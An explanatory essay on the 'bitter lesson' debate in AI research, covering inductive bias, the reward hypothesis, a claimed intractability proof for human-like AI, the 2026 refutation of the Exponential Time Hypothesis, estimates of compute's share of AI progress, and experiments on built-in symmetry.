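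A learner that prefers simple explanations can exploit those patterns without knowing what the data is about. Goldblum and colleagues argue that neural networks have this preference. They report, for example, that networks designed for images can also compress the labels of data sets unrelated to images. If one preference works for so many subjects, Sutton can accept that every learner needs an inductive bias and still say that designers needn't supply a different one for each subject.

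This reply also depends on a claim about the world, though one with plenty of evidence. The reply doesn't show how well a general preference for simplicity compares with specific knowledge. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and switching languages can add a fixed number of bits. Those extra bits hardly matter with a billion examples, but in a medical study of 50 patients they could determine which explanation looks simplest. A doctor's knowledge may then be more useful than a general preference for simplicity, as Welling argued for other cases where data is scarce.

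### The reward hypothesis

Sutton is also known for the reward hypothesis, which he stated in 2004. It is the claim that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, that an agent receives over time. Reinforcement learning is built around this idea. If the hypothesis is true, researchers can concentrate on agents that maximise reward and leave it to users to describe what they want as a reward.

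In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling and colleagues replaced the vague phrase "goals and purposes" with preferences among possible courses of events, including gambles between them, and asked which preferences a reward can represent.

Four of the conditions are the standard axioms of rational choice, from work by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options, and either prefers one or is indifferent.
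- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble between B and C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Anyone whose preferences satisfy these axioms acts as if they assigned a number to every complete course of events and maximised the expected value. But a reward has to arrive step by step, so Bowling and colleagues added a fifth axiom that lets the total value be divided into a reward for each step.

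In the simplest case, where later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the new axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between two coin tosses. The first gives either "step t, then A" or "B alone". The second gives either "step t, then B" or "A alone". The agent must be indifferent because both tosses contain the same parts. Suppose t is eating breakfast, A is eating another breakfast and B is a walk. The first toss gives either two breakfasts or a walk, and the second gives either breakfast and a walk or one breakfast. Most people would prefer the second toss, because a second breakfast is worth less to someone who has already eaten. A fixed reward for each breakfast can't represent this preference. A designer could represent it by including in the agent's situation whether it has already eaten.

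*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks can't be expressed by a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation and action. Suppose a robot passes through two rooms and must turn left in both or right in both. Let the rewards be a for left and b for right in room 1, and c for left and d for right in room 2. The two good routes earn a + c and b + d, while the two bad routes earn a + d and b + c. Both pairs add up to a + b + c + d. If each good route earns 10, the bad routes together earn 20, so at least one earns at least as much as a good route. The arithmetic is much the same as in the two-point parity problem, and so is the solution, which is to make the reward in room 2 depend on what the robot did in room 1. The paper also gives efficient algorithms that determine whether a task is expressible and construct a suitable reward if it is.

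Other failures are harder to repair. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), anyone who accepts the hypothesis must exclude goals that can't be compared or measured on a common scale. Suppose a hospital wants a delivery robot that never accepts a risk of injuring a patient in exchange for speed. Continuity requires that some small chance of injury, with fast delivery otherwise, be exactly as good as a slow, safe delivery. The hospital can reject that trade, but then no ordinary reward represents its goal exactly.

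Bowling and colleagues specify the conditions under which the hypothesis holds, for both the agent's goals and its designer's, so they neither confirm nor refute it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, accordingly says that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". People who had been arguing over a slogan can now debate particular axioms and check whether their own application satisfies them.

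The result has little bearing on whether reinforcement learning is the best way to build capable systems. A reward can express a goal perfectly and still be useless for learning. As Patel pointed out, a model that guesses at random will practically never earn a reward for the correct answer to a problem. Bowling and colleagues also distinguish Sutton's hypothesis from the later "reward is enough" claim that intelligence can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A theorem about which goals a reward can express doesn't establish that claim.

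### A proof that human-like AI is intractable

The most direct attempt to settle a question of strategy by proof is *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024). The paper, by cognitive scientists and computer scientists, argues that building human-like AI by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the required resources grow too fast for any practical method. If it is right, laboratories that hope to reach human-level intelligence by machine learning are wasting their money.

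"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" describes an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can collect as many error-free examples as she likes of human behaviour in different situations, and she may use any learning method, present or future. A suitable program of limited size is known to exist. She only has to find, with a reasonable probability, a program whose behaviour is human-like somewhat more often than chance. For example, if 5 out of 100 possible behaviours are appropriate in each situation, a random program is right 5% of the time. Ingenia's program has to beat 5% by a margin that doesn't shrink too quickly as situations become more complex.

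The proof connects her task to an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone has a source of questions with yes-or-no answers, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either an efficient program below a certain size answers every question correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to find out which. Van Rooij and colleagues use a result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara that this is intractable.

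Suppose Ingenia did have an efficient learning method. Someone could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Run her method on examples from the source.
2. Test the resulting program on new examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the most accurate program.
4. If it clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists, and otherwise answer that none does.

This procedure would be efficient and almost always right. Since Perfect-vs-Chance has no efficient solution, Ingenia's method can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia Theorem. They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and that current systems are at best "decoys". They think systems that look human-like do so because people haven't tested them rigorously enough.

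In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024), a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, points out that the argument changes the meaning of "distribution" partway through. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, Ingenia's examples come from human behaviour. In the proof, they can come from any source that a computer can efficiently sample. Her method might work on human behaviour and fail on the strange sources that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard. The proof therefore shows that no efficient method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew, but it doesn't show that no efficient method can learn human behaviour.

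He shows the problem by applying the argument to other tasks. The mathematics does not depend on the examples being human behaviour, so the same argument would "prove" that no program can learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, something programs have done since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is trivial to learn.

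A proof about human behaviour would need a mathematical description of that behaviour, and nobody has one. Human behaviour is also highly structured. Recorded chess moves, for example, obey the rules of chess, which excludes most of the sources the proof allows. Real learning methods have inductive biases that may suit this structure, as convolution suits photographs. The sources covered by the proof can be as patternless as the problems in the no-free-lunch average, and Guerzhoy's reply resembles that of Goldblum and colleagues.

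A defender of the proof might answer that people can carry out almost any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour includes some that is impossible to learn. Guerzhoy considers someone who encrypts messages with a secret random key used only once. No program can predict the encrypted text without the key. But this is hardly a natural test of human-likeness, since another person couldn't predict the text either. To repair the proof this way, its defender would have to find an unlearnable part of human behaviour that also matters.

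Van Rooij and colleagues say that their ideal conditions make Ingenia's task easier than the real one, so if hers is intractable, the real one must be too. Guerzhoy replies that perfect data helps her, but having to learn from any source at all may be far harder than learning from people, so the theorem sets no lower limit on the real difficulty.

Their objection to the claim that human-level AI is inevitable still holds, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved the claim. But they also argue that anyone who makes it must have a provably efficient method for building such a system. That standard seems too high for ordinary forecasts, since Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton had no such proof before the 2012 ImageNet contest. A company can reasonably expect success based on past trends, as long as it doesn't call success certain.

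Even a sound version of the theorem wouldn't support built-in knowledge over general methods, because it lets Ingenia use any method. Built-in knowledge would help only by ruling out some of the possible sources, and a suitable inductive bias would help a general learner in the same way.

### When the assumption is an unproved conjecture

Computer scientists usually can't prove outright that a problem is hard. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the field lacks the tools to do so and relies on assumptions instead. A typical result has the form "if conjecture X is true, nobody can solve problem Y quickly", so even the mathematical part of the argument depends on an unproved conjecture.

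One such assumption was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for variables that satisfy every condition in a list. Each condition has three parts, such as "x is true or y is true or z is false". Trying every combination of values for n variables takes 2ⁿ attempts, or about a billion for 30 variables. The hypothesis is that, for some number c above 0, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps. If c were 0.1, every ten extra variables would double this minimum. A stronger version, SETH, concerns longer conditions and implies that no algorithm can improve much on trying every combination.

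These conjectures helped researchers decide what to work on. For example, the standard method for computing edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turns one string of letters into another, takes time proportional to the square of the strings' length. SETH implied that no method could be substantially faster, so a researcher who believed SETH had a good reason to work on something else.

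In October 2026 AI systems refuted both hypotheses. An internal Claude model found the core of an algorithm on 16 October, with no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). OpenAI's model found a similar result independently, and both companies produced proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), another post by Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Apart from a much smaller factor, it is 2 raised to a constant multiple of

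n · log log n / √(log n)

The fraction that multiplies n eventually falls below any fixed c, so the hypothesis is false. But the fraction falls very slowly. If we use base-2 logarithms and ignore the constant, it is about 1 for a thousand variables, 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰ variables and 0.02 for 2^1,000,000 variables. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that a simpler refutation appeared within a month or so.

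Results that depended on ETH or SETH have lost that support, but Fortnow stresses that this doesn't make them false. For example, ETH implied that no method for finding groups of mutual acquaintances in a network does essentially better, as the groups get larger, than checking every group of the right size. That may still be true. The researcher who gave up on edit distance has lost one reason for doing so, but still has no faster algorithm.

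The new algorithm doesn't settle whether P equals NP, because its running time still grows faster than any polynomial. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, such as n² or n³ steps. NP is the class whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and it includes 3-SAT. The algorithm also doesn't speed up every other problem in NP. Computer scientists can translate the travelling salesman problem into 3-SAT, but the translation adds too many variables. If n cities became n² variables, even an algorithm that took 2^(N/log N) steps for N variables would be far slower than the best existing method, which takes 2ⁿ or so steps.

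It also has almost no practical value, which makes it an extreme case of a claim that is true in the long run but irrelevant to any computation people can run. In a note titled *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider of TU Wien calculated that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the best bound stops being an exhaustive search only for inputs with at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with over 39,000 digits. On any input that fits in a computer's memory, the algorithm tries every possibility. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version will ever beat the method that practical programs use, which makes guesses and learns a new condition from each contradiction.

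The refutation doesn't affect three of the four cases, because Minsky and Papert's theorems, the no-free-lunch theorems and the results on reward don't assume that any computation is hard. The Ingenia Theorem does, but its assumption is different from the refuted one. It builds on Hirahara's proof, in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022), that a certain kind of learning is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient way to do it would give an efficient randomised way to solve every problem in NP. Most computer scientists still think that is impossible, and the new algorithm is far from achieving it. The refutation therefore doesn't affect the theorem or Guerzhoy's objection to what van Rooij and colleagues infer from it.

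Their statement that human-level situations would require "astronomical" resources is easier to challenge. NP-hardness, together with the usual assumption, implies only that the time eventually grows faster than any polynomial. As the 3-SAT algorithm shows, this may matter only for inputs larger than any computer could hold. Showing that a problem is infeasible at a realistic size requires a bound with specific numbers, and ETH was one of the standard starting points for stronger bounds.

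Researchers also believed these conjectures for a reason that resembles Sutton's argument from history. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), on the same blog, reproduces a two-year-old list of reasons for thinking that P and NP differ. The first is that many people had tried and failed to solve 3-SAT and similar problems efficiently, though the list adds that this "is not mathematical evidence". In 2016 Fortnow had warned that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions like SETH, but he thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them in the near future, a prediction that held for ten years. Repeated failure is evidence about the methods people have tried, and it became weaker evidence once AI systems could try others.

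### What theorems can do

A theorem can still rule out a universal claim. The no-free-lunch theorems prove that no general method beats all others on every possible problem. Sutton's supporters therefore have to say which problems they mean. "The problems that AI researchers care about" is a reasonable answer, but it turns the bitter lesson into a claim about the structure of those problems, which researchers can investigate.

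Engineers can also use theorems to work out which part of a design to change. Minsky and Papert proved that a machine with small detectors and a single layer of weights cannot recognise parity. A team that knew this could avoid spending money on such a machine and instead try larger detectors or a different kind of machine, which are the only ways around the proof.

Some theorems favour built-in knowledge, within limits. The symmetries of Go let a learner turn one training example into up to eight, and no experiment could overturn that arithmetic. But this helps a laboratory only if examples are scarce, and AlphaZero had plenty of practice games. A chemist with 500 measured molecules can't generate more so easily, and the molecules' symmetries hold in the data only as exactly as the measurements preserve them, so the chemist needs experiments on real data to find out how much a built-in symmetry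 helps.

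## How much of past progress came from computing power?

Published estimates of compute's share of past AI progress range from about 30% to more than 90%. Part of the spread arises because the studies cover different systems and periods. The estimates also differ because compute, algorithms and data work together, and researchers have several reasonable ways to divide the credit among them.

### Dividing the credit

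Researchers usually measure an algorithmic improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If an old training method needs 300 units of compute to reach a certain score and a new method needs 100, the new method has a gain of 3. A laboratory that uses 300 units with the new method should do as well as the old method would with 900, provided the gain is the same at that size. Researchers call the 900 units "effective compute".

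Nobody can observe the efficiency of a whole field directly, so researchers usually calculate it as the improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) compares this with how economists measure productivity, as the growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. This remainder can include better algorithms, better data and measurement errors.

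Researchers often turn multipliers into shares by counting factors of ten. If compute grew 1,000-fold and efficiency tenfold, effective compute grew 10,000-fold. Three of those four factors of ten came from compute, so by this method compute accounts for 75% of the growth.

Splitting the credit this way works only if compute and algorithms each add the same gain with or without the other. Suppose a program scores 10 points. Ten times the compute raises its score to 30. A new algorithm alone leaves it at 10, because the algorithm helps only large models. With both, the program scores 60. Compute therefore adds 20 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages the two orders and gives compute 35 of the 50 points gained (70%) and the algorithm 15 (30%). But without the algorithm, the program would have lost 30 of those 50 points, so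 the algorithm was necessary for 60% of the gain even though its share is 30%.

### Chess and four other fields

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared performance with computing power in five fields:

| Field | Change with ten times the compute | Variation explained by compute | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
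| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | Error lower by 0.30–0.36 °F | 73–94% | 18–22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration by BP | Success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

The percentages measure how closely performance follows a straight line when compute grows by factors of ten. Some rest on very little data. About 200 papers yielded only five protein-folding systems with usable compute figures. For oil, Thompson and colleagues planned to study four companies but kept only BP, because the data for the others were too sparse or unreliable. They also removed the trend over time, since the easy wells are drilled first, so the 85% applies only to the remaining variation.

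A close correlation doesn't show that compute caused the improvement. Thompson and colleagues reply that engineers in these fields have tested the effect of compute directly. The US weather agency, for example, can run a forecast for two hours instead of one to see whether a faster computer would be worth buying. They add that organisations spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these machines because they expected better results. This is good evidence that compute helps, but it doesn't show that compute alone produced 88% of the progress in chess.

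Chess programs gained an average of 37.6 Elo points a year, while their computing power grew by 38% a year. At 242 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, that growth corresponds to about 34 points a year, or 90% of the gain. But programmers were also improving their software over the same years, and the chart would look the same if half of the 34 points came from those improvements. Thompson and colleagues accept a similar point in their conclusion, where they credit computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it".

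Their measure of compute in chess, the number of positions a program examined each second, is also questionable. It depends on the software as well as the machine, and it leaves out training, where AlphaZero used most of its compute.

Thompson and colleagues also cite a test that seems to contradict their result. A modern chess program on a single 1994 personal computer would have played at about Kasparov's level, several years before Deep Blue beat him with far more computing power. They add that old programs play much better on modern hardware.

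Both findings can be true. Suppose, for illustration, that better machines and better programs each add 1,000 Elo points on their own. Because programs and machines improved together historically, a chart of playing strength against compute would rise by the full 2,000 points, and compute would appear to explain all of it. The test on the 1994 computer changes only the program, so it isolates the program's contribution. It doesn't show that anyone could have written the program in 1994, since its programmers had two more decades of ideas to draw on and much faster machines for testing them.

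*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) summarises several similar tests from other fields. Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider ran 2019 programs for SAT, the family of logic problems that includes 3-SAT, on hardware from about 1999. These solved roughly as many problems as programs from the early 2000s did on 2019 hardware. In linear programming, which companies use to plan tasks such as delivery routes, software became nine times faster between about 2001 and 2020, and hardware 20 times faster. For the harder version in which some answers must be whole numbers, software became 50 times faster. Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits and cut its error rate by 60% with modern training techniques, without making the network larger.

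These tests supply some of the counterfactuals missing from the usual history of AI. In them, software contributed about as much to progress as hardware. But SAT solvers and planning software are very different from the systems in Sutton's essay, and nobody has published a test that separates the two contributions as cleanly for speech recognition or Go.

### A 22,000-fold gain in language models

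For language models, Ho and colleagues relied on published results. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on the same few collections of text, and fitted a scaling law in which every parameter and every token becomes more useful each year:

L = A / (N · e^(at))^α + B / (D · e^(bt))^β

L is the error, N the number of parameters, D the amount of training data and t the time in years. The constants a and b set how fast efficiency improves, and the other constants describe the scaling law. The team tried about 90 versions of the formula. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months.

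At that rate, efficiency would have grown 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, while training compute grew about a million-fold. Compute accounts for 58% of the combined gain, measured in factors of ten. Using Shapley values, Ho and colleagues attributed 60–95% of the improvement to scale and 5–40% to algorithms.

Their "scale" includes larger data sets, because training on more text takes more compute. In their comparison of GPT-3 with a network from 2012, 49% of the improvement came from extra parameters and 32% from extra data. Someone who thinks, as Anna Rogers does, that language models succeed because of the human text they are trained on could reasonably credit that 32% to the text rather than to computing power.

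Nobody has observed a 22,000-fold gain. Ho and colleagues call their calculation naive and say they found no gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. Models also grew larger while algorithms improved, so it is hard to separate the two effects with the formula.

Anson Ho has since sharply criticized the estimate. In *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, a 2026 post for Epoch AI, he says the formula assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time, which is "clearly false". The researcher Parker Whitfill calculated that correcting for this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. Ho's best guess for recent years is nevertheless a tenfold gain every year, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold, though this also covers training after the pre-training stage.

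### From LSTMs to transformers

If efficiency rose 22,000-fold, it should be possible to identify the inventions responsible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify them in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* using ablations, experiments that replace one part of a system with an older version and measure the loss in performance. They tested five kinds of component in a small transformer, such as the method for adjusting its parameters and the way it tracks word order. Most of the improvements raised efficiency less than twofold.

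The changes and the transformer design together gave a 7.9-fold gain over an older kind of network at this small size. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so some of them overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, including better data sets, and reached a total of about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

They suspected that some inventions become more valuable as compute grows. To test this, they compared transformers with LSTMs, the leading kind of language network before 2017. An LSTM reads one token at a time and keeps a running memory, so whatever it knows about earlier text has to fit into that memory. A transformer can look back at the earlier tokens directly. The team trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million. After subtracting an error floor of 1.9,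 they found

LSTM: 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

transformer: 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

where C is the training compute. As in the example of the two crossing curves, the exponents matter most. To match an LSTM trained with compute C, a transformer needs compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or about C^0.72. Its compute-equivalent gain therefore grows as C^0.28, which means it nearly doubles every time compute rises tenfold. In the experiments, it rose from 7.9 at a fairly high error to 29 at a lower one.

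The same curves imply that moving from LSTMs to early transformers gave a gain of about 352 times at the compute of a typical notable model in 2023. Dividing compute better between parameters and data multiplies that gain by another 3.7. Under the recipe of Kaplan and colleagues, a developer with 100 times the compute would use about 29 times the parameters but only 3.5 times the data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow about tenfold. The other improvements contribute a factor of about 2.6, which brings the total gain to roughly 3,360 times.

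On this account, the move to transformers and the new recipe make up 88% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Most of the progress came from one invention that helped more as computing budgets grew, rather than from a steady stream of discoveries. For small training runs of about 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware expected from Moore's law.

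The total of 3,360 is much less certain than the experiments behind it. The largest model tested had 29 million parameters, and Anson Ho describes the calculation as "heroically extrapolating" over five orders of magnitude of compute. If the gap between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The abstract for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, gave 6,930, and a later revision halved it. Gundlach and colleagues also found little published work on training large LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might have narrowed the gap. The experiments are good evidence that the transformer's advantage grew over the sizes tested, but they don't establish how large it became.

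Scale also makes the measured rate of algorithmic progress depend on the baseline. One example is a series of ever larger models with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some parts of the network for each token. Gundlach and colleagues assume that this design is twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer at any size. The gain over ordinary transformers therefore stays at a factor of two every year, which counts as zero algorithmic progress, but the same models show progress of 63% a year when measured against LSTMs.

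The research group Forethought thinks the assumed doubling is too low. Its *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites studies that put the gain from mixture-of-experts at a factor of 7 or even 20, and still rising with compute. If those studies are right, progress measured against ordinary transformers would be greater than zero, but it would still depend on the baseline.

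Cunningham and colleagues give a formula in which the usual accounting credits algorithms with progress nobody made. Let A be the quality of the algorithms and C the compute, and suppose that

capability = (the smaller of A and C) × C

If A is 100 and C rises from 10 to 100, capability rises from 100 to 10,000. Compute has grown tenfold and capability a hundredfold, so the usual method credits the remaining factor of ten to better algorithms, even though A hasn't changed. The extra compute has only let the system use algorithms it already had. If C then rises to 1,000, capability grows only tenfold, because the algorithms are now the limit.

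### Better data

Better data can also look like better algorithms. Anson Ho writes that most of the measured gain in software may have come from data, and credits the researcher Beren Millidge with the best case for this view. Developers used to train on raw web pages. They now filter the text heavily, add synthetic examples and tailor the mixture to the tasks they want a model to do well. They also buy training data from companies such as Surge AI, which had revenue of over $1 billion as of August 2025.

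Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can produce large efficiency gains, but some of the small model's apparent efficiency comes from compute used earlier to train the larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT, and its training took only 3% of BERT's compute. But BERT had to be trained first, so the two models together took 103% of BERT's compute.

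Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the effect of data more directly. They chose one public training recipe and one public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on different combinations, such as the 2019 recipe with the 2025 data. At 10¹⁹ operations, switching from the 2019 to the 2025 data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and switching from the 2019 to the 2025 recipe gave 3.7.

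Changing both brought a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. This is less than the 44-fold gain that would come from multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7, so these gains overlap, as in the ablations.

This is the best evidence so far that data matters more than the training recipe, but only for small models. Patel and Han suggest that careful selection may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from messier text. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the data helped at low compute but hurt at high compute. The result also depends on the test, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. Models trained on the Pile, a data set that includes patents and legal opinions, scored worse than models trained on an older collection of web pages, but a company building a legal assistant might well prefer the Pile.

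### The leading models and the rest

The strongest recent evidence for the importance of compute comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026). They analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They used a regression to divide performance between training compute, progress shared by the whole field, the advantages of particular companies, and factors specific to each model.

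Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the differences in performance among the leading models to compute. They compare Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first year of their data, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best at the end. After a correction for guessing, the score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers). Compute contributed +2.9, more than the whole improvement, while shared progress added +0.7 and company advantages +0.3. The remaining −1.3 arises because GPT-4.5 was less efficient by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 was by Meta's.

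Across all 809 models, however, compute explains only 32% of the variation. Nearly half comes from differences between individual models that none of the other factors explain. Even within one company, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match the performance of one at the 90th percentile.

The two results are consistent because a factor's share depends on how much it varied. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times the compute of Llama 2 70B, while shared progress over the whole period amounted to only a 7.5-fold gain. Methods made much more difference among smaller models, where the compute a major developer needed to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold in about two years.

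Mertens and colleagues had to use outside estimates of compute for GPT-4.5 and other private models, but leaving these models out didn't change the broad result. They excluded models that reason at length before answering. When they added ten of these, compute remained the largest factor but mattered less. Since the data end in March 2025, the 80–90% figure applies to the era of pre-training and is weak evidence about the models companies sell now.

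### From shares to strategy

Even if compute produced 80% of past progress, it doesn't follow that a laboratory should spend 80% of its money on compute.

Computing power, data and algorithms improved together. Bengio and colleagues report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, data sets 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency two- to sixfold. These records include no long period in which compute grew without new ideas, so they can't show what compute would have achieved alone. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that a laboratory still using LSTMs in 2023 would have needed about 350 times as much compute as one using an early transformer for the same performance.

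Some ideas also matter because they let a laboratory use more compute. As models grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow. Patel and Han think the main achievement of model research was to remove these obstacles, but their own experiment used small models, so it hardly measures this. An analysis that counts only the size of a training run may give no credit to an idea that made the run possible.

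Compute's share of past progress also partly reflects past strategy. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute had stopped growing in 2015, they might have looked for methods that get more out of small training runs. Nobody knows how much they would have found. A laboratory that dismisses such methods because of the historical record would be relying on a period when few people had a reason to look for them.

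A laboratory needs to know how much progress its next dollar will buy. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a right answer. A method with a compute-equivalent gain of 7.5 adds 0.69, nearly as much. Suppose a laboratory spends $10 million on compute. Ten times as much would cost another $90 million. If a research team could find the better method for $20 million, the laboratory should hire the team, even if most past progress came from compute. If the team would probably fail, or take ten years, the laboratory should buy more compute instead.

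Finally, these studies don't compare compute with built-in knowledge, which is what Sutton and his critics disagree about. They all count the transformer as an algorithm, but it assumes less about language than an LSTM and benefits more from extra compute. Sutton could therefore claim much of the progress credited to algorithms as evidence for his view. The progress credited to data supports Rogers more than Sutton, at least where people wrote the text or decided which of it was worth learning from.

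## What do direct comparisons of the two approaches show?

Researchers can directly compare built-in knowledge with learning by training two systems on the same task and data, one with a particular piece of knowledge in its design and one without it. Because a laboratory can train both in the same week on the same machines, faster hardware or an extra decade of research can't explain why one does better, whereas they could explain the historical victories in chess and Go.

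The best experiments train both kinds of model at many sizes and fit a scaling law to each kind, because the two error curves may cross.

Most of these experiments concern symmetry, which Sutton would leave for the system to learn. Symmetry is convenient to test because the knowledge is exactly true and designers can often remove it without changing most of the network.

### Building in a symmetry

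Suppose a network draws an arrow to show which way a parked car faces in an aerial photograph. Turning the photograph by 90 degrees should turn the arrow by 90 degrees too. The network is equivariant to rotation if its design guarantees that the arrow turns by the same angle as the photograph, for every photograph and every angle.

Ordinary networks give no such guarantee. They receive the photograph as a list of numbers, and turning it changes nearly all of them. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* describes the same problem with proteins, which are entirely different objects to a computer when rotated even slightly. Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026), in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*, give a small example. Many networks contain a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. This step leaves an arrow with coordinates (1, 1) unchanged. If the arrow is first turned 180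 degrees to (−1, −1), the step changes it to (0, 0), and the arrow disappears. Designers of equivariant networks have to replace every such step with a more specialised one, which often runs more slowly.

Data augmentation is the usual alternative. Designers keep the ordinary network and add rotated copies of each photograph to the training data, with the arrows rotated to match. The network then learns the symmetry approximately. Brooks would count this as human knowledge too, since someone must know that the arrow should turn with the car. But that knowledge is in the data, so the same network could learn something else from different data.

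Designers can also run the trained network on several turned copies of a new photograph, turn the answers back and average them. In *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026), a network trained on turned copies but used without this averaging missed an accuracy target that the equivariant network reached. With averaging, it did as well as the equivariant network. Averaging requires extra computation every time someone uses the network.

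### A test with colliding objects

*Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) used simulated scenes in which three to ten solid objects fall and collide. The simulator produced 400,000 scenes of 96 time steps each. The surface of each object is a mesh of triangles. A network receives the positions of the triangles at two moments and must predict their positions at a third. If the whole scene is rotated, including the direction of gravity, the correct prediction rotates with it.

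The team compared a standard transformer with the Geometric Algebra Transformer, which has a similar overall design but represents positions, directions and rotations in a form that turns correctly with the scene. Neither network depended on the order in which the triangles were listed, and both treated each object as rigid, which had improved accuracy substantially in early tests. The experiment therefore tested the value of adding one more piece of structure to networks that already had some.

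The training runs used between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ operations. At each budget the team tried several ways of dividing compute between a larger network and longer training. This mattered because the two designs needed different treatment. By the fitted laws, with ten times the compute the standard transformer should be about twice as large and train on five times as much data, while the equivariant one should be almost five times as large and train on twice as much. At the best division, the errors were

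standard: 1.03 · C^(−0.268)

equivariant: 0.14 · C^(−0.236)

where C is the number of operations. The equivariant network had roughly half the error at every budget tested. To halve its own error, the standard transformer would need 2^(1/0.268), or about 13, times the compute. These runs had practically unlimited data, so the advantage wasn't merely a remedy for a shortage of examples.

A second set of runs fixed the compute at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the number of distinct examples by a factor of 100,000. The standard transformer fell further behind the equivariant one as examples became scarcer. Augmentation largely closed this gap, and after thousands of passes through a small augmented data set, the standard transformer was as accurate as the equivariant one. When data was plentiful enough that the network saw each example only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant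 network kept its advantage.

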